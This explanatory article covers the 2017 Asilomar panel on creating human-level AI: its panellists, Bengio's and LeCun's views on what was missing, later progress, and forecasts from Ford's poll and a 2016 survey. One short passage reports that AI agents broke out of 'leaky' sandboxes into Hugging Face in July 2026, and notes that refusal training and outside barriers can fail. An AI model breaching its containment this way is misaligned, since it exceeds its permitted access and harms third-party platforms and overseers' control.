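# The 2017 Asilomar panel "Creating Human-Level AI: How and When?"

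## The panel and the records that survive

On the morning of Saturday 7 January 2017, eight artificial intelligence researchers and executives sat on a panel at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss whether anyone would build human-level AI and, if so, when and how. The panel was part of Beneficial AI 2017, a two-and-a-half-day conference organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works on the large-scale risks of powerful technologies. Human-level AI means, roughly, AI that can do the intellectual tasks people can, about as well as they can. No such system existed at the time.

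The fullest account of the event is its programme, *Beneficial AI 2017* (Ariel Conn, 2017), which lists a session from nine o'clock to noon under the heading "Creating human-level AI: Will it happen, and if so, when and how?" The organisers also asked which key obstacles remained, and how engineers could make future systems more robust, so that the systems would do what people want without crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked. Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave talks. Hassabis and LeCun, but not Kurzweil, then joined six others for the panel.

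Conn names no moderator and gives no running time for the video. The panel shared a three-hour session with three talks, so it ran for less than three hours. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a typical three-hour session at that earlier conference as a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel, which opened with brief remarks from the panellists who had not yet given a talk. If Asilomar followed the same pattern, at least five of the eight panellists would have begun with a short statement.

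### The panellists

Two of the eight worked at universities. Anca Dragan was an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley. According to *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), she was also a co-principal investigator at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to make machines pursue what people actually want. Yoshua Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and head of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms.

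LeCun divided his time between New York University and Facebook's AI research laboratory. Hassabis was co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. CSAR's *Towards General Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a listing for a lecture he gave that March, also lists him as vice president of engineering at Google DeepMind. Guru Banavar was a vice president of IBM Research. Conn's *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (2017) also lists him as chief science officer for cognitive computing, IBM's name for its AI business. Tom Gruber, who co-created the voice assistant Siri, worked at Apple.

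The remaining two came from research institutes. Jürgen Schmidhuber was at the Swiss AI Lab (IDSIA), and Oren Etzioni represented the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Microsoft Research's *Panel*, an undated listing for a different debate about progress in AI, lists Etzioni as the Allen Institute's chief executive.

The panelists were people who built AI systems. The philosophers and the best-known writers on AI risk spoke in the afternoon. Four of the eight panelists, Bengio, Schmidhuber, Hassabis and LeCun, had sat on a similar panel about the future of deep learning at a machine learning conference in 2015.

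### The conference and the state of AI

Beneficial AI 2017 was the sequel to a smaller Future of Life Institute (FLI) meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. That meeting had led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons, which tens of thousands of people signed, according to the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The Asilomar event began with a two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants, followed by the main conference, where economists, lawyers and philosophers joined the computer scientists. Elon Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn were among the sponsors and also spoke.

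The caption to the group photograph, which also lists people who missed the picture, names more than 150 attendees. They include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind. The caption leaves out Hassabis, who also attended. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was there, described the event in his Slate Star Codex post *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". He also noted that many of the prominent researchers there were publicly sceptical of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

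The conference's main product was a set of 23 principles. The organisers polled attendees on competing drafts and, as they explain in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. The most relevant to the panel is Principle 19 in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which begins "There being no consensus" and states that people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities. Nearly all participants could support this statement that they had no consensus, which gives no date for human-level AI.

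In March 2016, ten months before the panel, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Alexander heard at Asilomar that AlphaGo had become much better since that match, and that its creators were trying to understand what optimal play would look like. The Go victory was the most famous of several results from the period. Bengio (2017), in *Creating Human-Level AI*, the slides for a talk he gave the day before the panel, listed speech recognition, computer vision and machine translation among the recent breakthroughs.

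All of these relied on deep learning. A deep learning system is a network with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "dog". The word "deep" refers only to the number of layers. Engineers train the network by showing it many examples and adjusting the weights a little each time so that its outputs improve.

Researchers distinguish three ways to train such a system, and LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, sorted them by what the machine has to predict:

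- In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, and the machine learns to predict the label.
- In unsupervised learning, which researchers now often call self-supervised, nobody supplies labels. The machine predicts one part of the data from another, for instance the next frames of a video from the frames so far.
- In reinforcement learning, the machine tries out actions and receives a reward now and then, a single number that tells it how well it is doing. It learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible in the long run.

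A single system can use more than one kind of learning. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate moves from human games, which is supervised learning, and then improved it by reinforcement learning as it played against itself. The distinction mattered at Asilomar because LeCun and Bengio held that the field's commercial successes depended on supervised learning and that supervised learning would not be enough.

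Conn's programme uses "human-level AI" for the morning session and "human level general AI" and "human-level AGI" for the afternoon, without defining any of them. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can handle nearly any cognitive task, and most writers treat it as a synonym for human-level AI. But AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is much harder than matching a typical person at intellectual work, because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to cost less than workers. Two people who agree about the pace of research could therefore give dates many years apart, and panellists who never settled on a definition might not know whether they disagreed.

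### Events with similar titles

The panel is easy to confuse with other events. The programme gives it no title apart from the session heading, and the organisers first used the wording "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" in Puerto Rico, twice in two days. The table lists the events that share the subject or the wording.

| Event | Date | Who took part | Record on FLI's programme pages |
|---|---|---|---|
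| Rich Sutton's talk "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", Puerto Rico | 3 January 2015 | Sutton | Slides |
| Session and panel with the same title, Puerto Rico | 4 January 2015 | Talks by Hassabis, Dileep George and Tom Mitchell; panellists included Joscha Bach, Richard Mallah, Francesca Rossi and Sutton | Slides from George and Mitchell |
| Workshop panel "Will we ever build human-level AI?", Asilomar | 4 January 2017 | Tom Dietterich, Manuela Veloso, Bart Selman and Schmidhuber | None |
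| Bengio's talk "Creating Human-Level AI", Asilomar | 6 January 2017 | Bengio | Slides and video |
| Kurzweil's talk, Asilomar | 7 January 2017, morning | Kurzweil | Video |
| The panel on creating human-level AI, Asilomar | 7 January 2017, morning | Dragan, Hassabis, Banavar, Etzioni, Gruber, Schmidhuber, LeCun and Bengio | Video |
| Superintelligence panel, Asilomar | 7 January 2017, afternoon | Selman, David Chalmers, Musk, Tallinn, Nick Bostrom, Kurzweil, Stuart Russell, Sam Harris and Hassabis | Video |

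Kurzweil's talk is the easiest to confuse with the panel, because it belongs to the same session. The Lifeboat Foundation's later repost, *Creating Human-Level AI* (2022), gives the title of the talk's video as "Creating Human-Level AI: How and When | Ray Kurzweil", so a reference to the title alone could mean either the talk or the panel. In *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017*, an early viewer, pinouchon (2017), recommended a video called "Creating Human-level AI: How and When?" without naming a speaker, although every other entry in the list names one. The omission might mean that the video showed the panel of eight, or it might be an oversight.

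Sutton's slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, are undated and could be mistaken for part of the Asilomar session, because Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, was at both conferences. They include explicit probabilities for the arrival of human-level AI, so the mistake would misdate a forecast by two years. The Puerto Rico programme lists the talk on 3 January 2015, and the content fits that date. One slide extends the trend in computer Go to a machine world champion in 2025, which was a reasonable extrapolation in January 2015 but would have been a strange thing to show after AlphaGo's victory over Lee, to an audience that included AlphaGo's makers.

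The superintelligence panel is much better known than the other Saturday discussion, largely because Musk was on it. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and conference organiser, moderated it. Its members took human-level AI as given and discussed what would happen next and what people should want to happen. Only Hassabis sat on both panels. The afternoon panel's remarks about how quickly machines might move past human ability are therefore poor evidence of what the morning's speakers thought about reaching that level.

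### What survives of the panel

FLI ran both conferences on terms meant to let people speak freely. In Puerto Rico it admitted no media and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. At Asilomar the understanding was called "FrieNDA", a pun on "friend" and "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). Conn explains that FLI therefore posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, though she expected almost everything to go up. Alexander writes that conference policy also discouraged any "blow-by-blow description of who said what", so that nobody would have to worry about how others might report their words. Accordingly, his post gives ten general impressions, mostly without names, and none of them is about the panel.

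Most of the morning survives on video, and the programme links recordings of the three talks and the panel. LeCun also released the slides for his talk, but Hassabis and Kurzweil did not. Bengio's talk from the previous day has both video and slides. Schmidhuber's slides from a short talk at the workshop on 4 January are also online, so three of the eight panellists left some written material from that week.

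The video is the only direct record of what the eight participants said to one another. The panel has no slides and no published transcript. The programme doesn't include a transcript, nor does *BAI Videos* (Conn, 2017), the page where FLI gathered the recordings that February, and none has surfaced elsewhere. No attendee published a summary like Cho's *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015*, which covers an earlier panel with Bengio, Schmidhuber, Hassabis and LeCun.

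Attendees' recollections add a few details. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, named LeCun's talk as a highlight because he had not previously heard LeCun's plan for extending deep networks into complete agents, which perceive, plan and act. The philosopher Patrick Lin told the institute that Dragan "had a great piece on human-robot interaction". He did not say where he heard it. The programme lists her only on this panel, so he may well have meant her opening remarks, but she could equally have presented the work in a breakout session, for which the programme names no speakers.

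On 19 January, twelve days after the panel, FLI also published interviews with Dragan and Banavar about the Asilomar principles. When asked for the highlights of the conference, Dragan named the mixture of people and topics, and Banavar named the chance to meet people. Neither mentioned the panel. Written evidence of the panellists' views on human-level AI has to come from such interviews, their slides, and what they said and wrote on other occasions.

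## What two speakers' slides said was missing

Bengio's and LeCun's slides described obstacles to human-level AI, and the two speakers agreed about many of them. Neither speaker's slides gave a date for human-level AI.

Bengio headed his assessment of the field "Still Far Away". Besides the field's dependence on supervised learning, he complained that networks relied on superficial clues. A network might learn, for example, that green in the background means that a photograph contains an animal. It would then do well on pictures like those it had trained on and miss a dog on a sofa. He added that networks were poor at forming abstract ideas and at connecting events far apart in time. His list of what was missing had seven items:

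- more autonomous learning, without labels
- discovery of the causes that underlie the data
- model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict its environment and can therefore reason about dangers it has rarely met
- enough computing power for models that hold as much knowledge as a person
- the ability to work on several time scales at once
- real understanding of language, which he thought would require common sense and would also solve the problem of generating language
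- a large store of knowledge that allows one-shot learning, meaning learning something new from a single example

### Learning without labels

About 95% of machine learning applications used supervised learning, according to *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI* (LeCun and Vodrahalli, 2017), the notes of a lecture LeCun gave that November. At Asilomar, LeCun argued that supervised learning could not lead to "real" AI because labels carry too little information. He measured that information in bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so a label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits. He also compared three kinds of learning to the parts of a cake.

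| Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per sample | Part of the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | An occasional reward | A few bits | Cherry |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits | Icing |
| Unsupervised | Any part of its input from any other part | Millions of bits | Sponge |

A large network needs information to set its many weights. LeCun quoted an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds. Dividing connections by seconds shows that a brain would need about 100,000 pieces of information every second, a rate that only the senses provide.

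A weak point in the argument is that much of a video is repetition or noise, which LeCun partly conceded when he called the millions of bits "unreliable". For example, the exact flicker of leaves in the wind takes many bits to record, but a viewer learns almost nothing from it.

LeCun was right about the method, and researchers did stop depending on labels. But they succeeded first with text, although his count of bits suggested that video was the better source. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word or word fragment from the ones before it, and the text itself supplies the right answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, each prediction provides at most about 16 bits, so a passage of 1,000 fragments provides at most about 16,000, far fewer than LeCun's figure for video. The volume of text made up for this, and people had already filtered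 it, since they mostly write down what they consider worth saying.

The change took a few years. In *Learning World Models* (July 2018), LeCun still attributed almost all practical applications to supervised learning. He also described an intermediate step in which his colleagues at Facebook trained a network to predict which hashtags users had attached to 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs. They then retrained it on standard image tasks and beat several records. Language models are also trained broadly first and then adapted.

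### Attention

The design that made large language models practical grew out of something Bengio listed as progress already made. His group had helped to develop attention, a technique that lets a network choose where to look. When a translation program is about to produce a French word, it gives each word i of the English sentence a score sᵢ. It turns the scores into weights with the formula

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

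so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The network then takes a weighted average of its internal descriptions of the English words. If the next French word is "chat", most of the weight should fall on "cat", wherever it stands in the sentence. Small changes in the scores make small changes in the result, which allows the ordinary training procedure to improve them. Bengio pointed out that Google had adopted the technique for Google Translate, with large gains when people rated the translations.

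In June 2017, five months after the conference, researchers at Google introduced the transformer. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer uses attention throughout, so it can relate every word directly to every other, and during training the computer can process all the words at once. This let companies train much larger networks on much more text. The transformer also solved much of Bengio's problem of connecting distant events, at least for events within the text a model can read at one time.

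### Learning from few examples

Bengio's main theoretical argument explained why deep learning worked at all. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of variables, a difficulty known as the curse of dimensionality. In *Foundations and Challenges of Deep Learning*, an earlier lecture that used some of the same slides, he gave the example of a picture with a million black or white pixels. There are 2 to the power of one million such pictures. No set of examples can cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so a machine that assumes nothing about the world cannot learn about it.

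The assumption he proposed was compositionality, the idea that complicated things are combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network learns n features of people in photographs, such as whether a person wears glasses, is female or is a child. The steps are then:

1. If detecting one feature takes about k weights, detecting n features takes about n × k.
2. A network needs a number of examples roughly proportional to its number of weights, so the examples it needs also grow in proportion to n.
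3. But n yes-or-no features distinguish 2ⁿ kinds of people. With 100 features that is more than 10³⁰, nearly all of which the network has never seen.

The network can handle combinations it hasn't seen, such as a girl with glasses and yellow shoes, because it learns about glasses from anyone who wears them. Older methods, such as decision trees, divide the possible inputs into regions and require examples from each one, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

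All this depends on the features being meaningful on their own. Bengio admitted this and said that people were "incredibly lucky" to live in a world where composition works. He cited an experiment from Antonio Torralba's laboratory at MIT as support. The researchers trained a network only to recognise types of places, but people who examined its internal units found that many responded to recognisable things such as animals, tables or lighting.

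The argument shows that a network can learn from relatively few examples if it finds the right features, but not that training will find them. A network that mistakes greenery for an animal has found the wrong ones. This is presumably why Bengio still listed the discovery of causes as missing. He suggested that the right features correspond to things an agent can control independently, which it could discover only by acting in the world. Language models instead learned from what people had written. Researchers still disagree about whether these models have found the underlying causes.

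One-shot learning arrived in a form that neither speaker put on his slides. From about 2020, users found that if they put an example into a language model's prompt, the text they give it, the model would follow the pattern without any change to its weights. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works by showing models a computational problem with its solution, then testing them on a new problem of the same type. Qwen 3.6 Plus, a Chinese model, solved 94% of the new problems when the solution included an explanation and program code, but only 6% when it was just the answer. Models can learn a procedure from a single example if someone spells it out, but are much worse at working it out themselves.

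### Common sense

LeCun's central claim was that machines lacked common sense and would have to acquire it by observing the world. He gave the example of a sentence with two possible endings: "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large/small". "It" refers to the trophy if the last word is "large" and to the suitcase if the last word is "small". The grammar is the same in both versions, so to tell which is meant, a reader has to know that a big object won't fit in a small container.

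He defined common sense as the ability to fill in the blanks. People infer the hidden part of an object from the visible part, the future from the past, and a missing word from the rest of the sentence. He concluded that a machine trained to predict missing parts of its data would acquire common sense.

Bengio was soon proved right on his own example. By 2019, language models that had learned from text and then had some training on similar puzzles answered more than 90% of a standard set of such sentences correctly. Bengio had expected that a machine that understood language would also be able to generate it. Researchers instead trained models to generate text, and found that the models could then answer questions that seemed to need understanding.

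LeCun does not accept that this settles the matter. On slides for a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) again asked what was missing and again listed world models and common sense. But he now said that machines must learn how the world works "not just from text", and he gave physical examples, such as a ten-year-old's ability to learn to clear the dinner table in one go. This looks a little like changing the standard, since in 2017 he had used a sentence about a suitcase to show what machines could not do without knowledge of the world. In his defence, his 2017 definition already included predicting the consequences of one's actions, which a puzzle about a pronoun does not test. The success of language models on those puzzles probably means both that text contains a good deal of knowledge about physical objects and that the puzzles were easier than they looked.

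### Predicting an uncertain future

Machines learning from video would have to handle the possibility of several different things happening next. LeCun explained that a network trained to minimise its error predicts the average of all plausible futures. If a person in a video might step left or right, the network predicts a blur in the middle.

He called generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014, "extremely promising" as a solution. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator receives the frames so far, X, together with some random numbers, Z, and produces a possible continuation. The discriminator receives X and a continuation, Y, and calculates a number, F(X,Y), that should be low for real continuations and high for generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator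 to produce continuations that get a low number. A blurry average no longer works, because the discriminator can easily learn that real frames are sharp. Different values of Z can produce different continuations, each of which should look real.

LeCun showed predictions of five and fifty frames of video, and conceded that they were far from a complete solution. Bengio was more reserved, describing GANs as part of the current frontier but hard to train and unsatisfactory at extracting abstract ideas. On the same slide, he noted that autoregressive models, which generate data one piece at a time from the pieces before, were easier to train. That family includes language models and later became the dominant approach.

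GANs lost their lead in image generation to diffusion models in the early 2020s. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, then creates a new one by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Training is more stable than for a GAN because there are no competing networks to keep in balance. Most of the well-known video generators since 2024 also use diffusion, and their clips are far longer and sharper than anything LeCun could show in 2017. A system that draws convincing video may still not understand the physics in it. Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, uses a different method, which he calls a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A system of this type predicts an abstract summary of what will happen, so it doesn't have to draw details that nobody could predict.

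### An agent that plans

Prediction was only one part of the complete agent on LeCun's slides. The agent he proposed has five parts, and chooses an action in this way:

1. Perception estimates the current state of the world.
2. The actor proposes an action.
3. The world model, which LeCun labelled a simulator, predicts what would happen next.
4. The critic estimates the long-term cost of that outcome. The objective defines what counts as a cost.
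5. The agent repeats the process for several imagined steps and picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

LeCun did not present the idea as new. Engineers had long planned machines' movements by simulating them, and in 1991 Sutton had described a learning agent that tries out actions in an internal simulation. The missing part was a world model that a machine could learn from observation. Without one, an agent has to learn by trial and error, which LeCun wrote worked in games but not really in the real world.

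Since 2024, companies have made trial and error work on a large scale in another setting, by letting trained language models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. The resulting "reasoning models" work through a problem at length before they answer. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a study from July 2026, uses a common version of the method, in which the model writes a group of answers to the same problem and training favours those that score better than the rest. This fits LeCun's cake quite well, since the reward comes last and adds only a few bits of information at a time. But trial and error, the cherry, turned out to matter more than his picture suggests.

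LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software development, the fields where this training works best. In October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that elsewhere, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). These are large exceptions, but in both fields a computer can easily check many answers, while a robot in a kitchen gets slow, expensive and ambiguous feedback.

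### What the agent should want

An agent of this kind does whatever its objective rewards, so LeCun proposed an objective with two components. One is a "safeguard" that nobody can change, which he compared to an instinct. The other is an estimate of what the agent's human trainers value. The system would learn this estimate using the idea behind GANs. It adjusts its objective until it can tell the trainers' actions from the agent's, and the agent then adjusts its behaviour to score better on that objective. Bengio also thought machines would have to learn human values, partly because people do not agree on them well enough to write them down.

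The learned component became standard, but through a different technique. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare pairs of outputs, a network learns to predict which they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the system to produce outputs that the network scores highly. OpenAI later used this approach to train ChatGPT.

The fixed safeguard has no close equivalent in today's language models. Developers mostly train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and LeCun said in Seoul that such fine-tuning can keep models from giving dangerous answers. But fine-tuning changes the same weights as any other training, so later training can undo it. Developers therefore add barriers outside the model, but these can fail too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann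 LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun blamed poor oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, which are meant to isolate the agents, and said that the agents were doing what people had asked of them. His explanation is consistent with his view in 2017 that behaviour follows from design. It also counts against relying on a fixed safeguard, because engineers could make mistakes in a built-in instinct too, and nobody could correct them afterwards.

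### Learning after training, and the physical world

People keep learning all their lives, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can use information in its prompt but doesn't retain it once that text is gone. Further training can make the model worse at earlier tasks, because the updates for a new task overwrite weights that the earlier ones relied on.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight remedies on one small model, which had to learn three unrelated tasks in a row. A method that only rewrites the model's instructions improved its results on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. A method that trains the model while keeping it close to its previous behaviour was the only one to finish at or above the starting level on all three tasks. However, such methods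 were slow to replace outdated facts. The authors conclude that the kind of learning a model needs depends on the kind of change it faces.

Larger models have the same trouble. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave models a series of related problems, such as 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose layout changes halfway through. It compared each model's score with its score when it saw every problem in isolation. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the entire history in its prompt, achieved about 25% of the possible improvement, more than systems with specially built memories. A common failure was persisting in an early mistake despite feedback. In Cheng and colleagues' puzzle games, only one of five models clearly benefited from solving earlier puzzles. Neither group tested the models released in autumn 2026, so the gap may now be smaller.

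LeCun has changed his mind least about the item on acting in the physical world. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to build world models and raised a reported $1 billion to do so (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), LeCun, who has a company to promote, predicts that the next breakthrough will come from world models and not from ever-larger language models. His evidence is that no robot can do a new task without training and no car can drive itself everywhere, while any teenager learns to drive in a few hours (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, a Chinese account of the same event). The comparison leaves out the years the teenager has already spent watching the world, but LeCun thinks that machines need the same preparation.

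The results so far are modest. In November 2026, NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) described a world model LeCun helped develop that adjusts during planning if, for example, an object weighs less than it predicted. A month earlier, Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, proposed pairing world models with faster systems that choose a robot's movements. According to 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, Garrido presented a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks.

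## What the panellists and their field forecast

No written account gives the eight panellists' answers at Asilomar. At least six of them discussed the prospects for human-level AI elsewhere between January 2016 and August 2018. All six thought it was possible, but only LeCun gave a number of years.

### The panellists on other occasions

A year before the panel, LeCun and his colleagues held a symposium on the future of AI at New York University. Hassabis told the audience that human-level AI would be a system, or a set of systems, that could do "all these different things humans can do, better". Doing them better is a harder target than the term "human-level" suggests. In *The Future of AI*, Tegmark (2016) paraphrases Hassabis as hoping for major progress within decades, which doesn't necessarily mean he expected human-level AI by then.

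At the same symposium Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, said that people commonly made the mistake of thinking either that human-level AI was only a couple of years away or that it was so distant that nobody needed to consider it. Tegmark thought Shanahan had captured the consensus. If so, the consensus was compatible with almost any date from the early 2020s to late in the century.

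In a report of another event, the Future of Life Institute quotes LeCun as not wanting to discuss human-level intelligence "because I don't know what that means really". He and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, considered AGI too distant to spend time on, and both raised the possibility of another "AI winter", in which research stalls for years or decades. The report is undated, but Ng left Baidu in March 2017, so LeCun made the remark around the time of the panel or earlier. Remarks like these, made in front of an audience, are decent evidence of a speaker's general attitude but poor evidence of a forecast, because speakers rarely have time to define their terms and someone else chooses which sentences to report.

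Schmidhuber gave the shortest answer. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), a June feature, the magazine asked him when computers would be as capable as the brain, and he replied "Soon." His reasons were mostly about hardware:

1. Computing becomes roughly ten times cheaper every five years, and has done since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer about 75 years earlier.
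2. Fifteen such steps multiply to 10¹⁵. Zuse's machine managed about one operation per second, so the same money would buy about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2017.
3. All 10 billion human brains of the near future together probably can't perform more than 10³⁰ meaningful operations per second, which works out at no more than 10²⁰ for each brain.

He did not give a date for "soon", but his figures allow a rough calculation. Getting from 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ takes five more tenfold increases, or 25 years, so a machine at the price of Zuse's would match a brain in about 2042. In the same feature, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would put the date between 2022 and 2032. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so the same price trend gives dates up to twenty years apart.

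A computer as fast as a brain also needs the right software. Bostrom expected the hardware to catch up fairly soon but found progress in algorithms harder to predict. Schmidhuber was less worried because he believed that researchers already knew how to build curious, creative machines that pursue their own goals, and that these methods would work on a larger scale. He offered no trend or measurement to support this, which makes it the weaker half of his argument.

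### Four panellists in Ford's interviews

The most careful statements come from *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews by the writer Martin Ford. He spoke to 23 prominent researchers and entrepreneurs between February and August 2018, including Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis and Etzioni. Ford says each person could revise and expand the edited transcript. This format let people explain their reasoning and reconsider their answers, but it also let them remove rash but honest guesses.

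Bengio told Ford, "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," and said only that human-level AI would not arrive in the next few years. He borrowed a comparison from LeCun, in which researchers climbing a hill see the other hills behind it only when they near the top, and cannot tell how many there are.

LeCun used the same picture, with mountains, but was willing to estimate how long the first would take. He thought it would probably take ten years to find a way for machines to learn how the world works by observation and for this to have practical consequences. That had to happen well before human-level AI. Other problems would then appear, so AGI "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years". He wasn't sure how long it would take, but he had no doubt it would come eventually.

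The first mountain accounts for only ten of those 50 to 100 years. The other 80 to 90% of the estimate is an allowance for problems nobody had met yet. A reader could therefore accept all of LeCun's technical analysis of what was missing and still halve or double his forecast.

Hassabis named milestones instead of dates. He wanted machines to learn abstract concepts and apply them in unfamiliar situations, to understand language better, and to manipulate symbols as older AI programs had done, but with newer methods. He said DeepMind was "a long way from all of those", although it had already passed some earlier milestones, such as AlphaGo.

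Hassabis was more confident about the route. He argued that reinforcement learning would probably be sufficient for general intelligence if engineers could scale it up enough, because the brain uses a form of it. Dopamine neurons track the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got, and the brain strengthens its connections accordingly. Hassabis took this as evidence that the method could scale, which gave him a reason to persist when an experiment failed. But a brain also has structure that evolution provided, so its example doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is sufficient alone, and Hassabis himself said that machines would need supervised and unsupervised learning too. LeCun, whose slides had already dismissed pure trial and error outside games, told Ford that a car learning this way would have to drive off a cliff 10,000 times before it learned not to.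 A year after sharing a stage, the two men still disagreed about which kind of learning machines should mainly rely on.

Etzioni thought AGI was achievable because the brain is made only of atoms and thinking is a form of computation. But he considered deep learning overhyped as a path to it, and compared its enthusiasts to a child who climbs a tree, points at the moon and says he is on his way there. He cited his institute's programs for taking school exams, which were the best available but earned about a D on full tests. They could represent photosynthesis easily, but struggled to infer that moving a plant from a dark room to a window makes it grow faster. Etzioni also doubted that common sense would emerge from more data, whereas Bengio told Ford he was sure it would emerge from learning.

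### Ford's poll

Ford also asked all 23 for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Five declined, and most of the other 18 answered on condition of anonymity. The mean of the 18 guesses was 2099, but hardly anyone's view was close to it:

| Guess | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 2029 to 2040 | 4 |
| 2041 to 2067 | 0 |
| 2068 to 2098 | 7 |
| 2118 to 2200 | 7 |

The group seems to have contained a small camp that expected human-level AI within about twenty years and a large one that did not expect to live to see it. Ten of the 18 guesses were exactly 50, 80, 100 or 150 years away. People who choose such round numbers probably just feel that it is very far away, so the difference between 2098 and 2118 means little.

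No one can work out how the four panellists voted, either. LeCun's spoken range was 2068 to 2118. Three people chose 2068 and three chose 2118, but he may have chosen neither. Bengio's refusal suggests he was one of the five who declined, though Ford does not name them.

Only two people let Ford publish their guesses under their names. Kurzweil, who spoke in the same session at Asilomar but was not on this panel, gave 2029, the earliest date in the poll and one he had defended for years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. They disagree partly about what counts as human-level AI. In IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would match and then overtake people in the areas where people were still better. Brooks rewrote the magazine's question to ask about machines "as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered that these were well over a century away.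 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, set a narrower test, the ability to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people can, and estimated that machines would reach it in 20 to 50 years.

Ford called his poll very informal. The answers were anonymous and private, so participants could not see how the others voted. The poll can reveal roughly how opinion divided among them, but each may have had a different idea of what the question meant. Ford also picked the participants for their prominence, so their answers cannot represent researchers in general.

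### The 2016 survey

A 2016 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues is a better source on the field as a whole. Grace and two of the others, Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, were at Asilomar, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the results, did not come out until May 2017. The team contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied.

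The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defined as machines that outdo human workers at every task. The researchers told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider when the technology would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it. Some respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others gave the probability that it would exist by certain dates.

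To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI existing by year t, the combined forecast of n people is the average of their curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The combined forecast reached a 10% probability after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. So the survey's respondents gave an earlier date than Ford's much more famous group, for a target that was probably harder.

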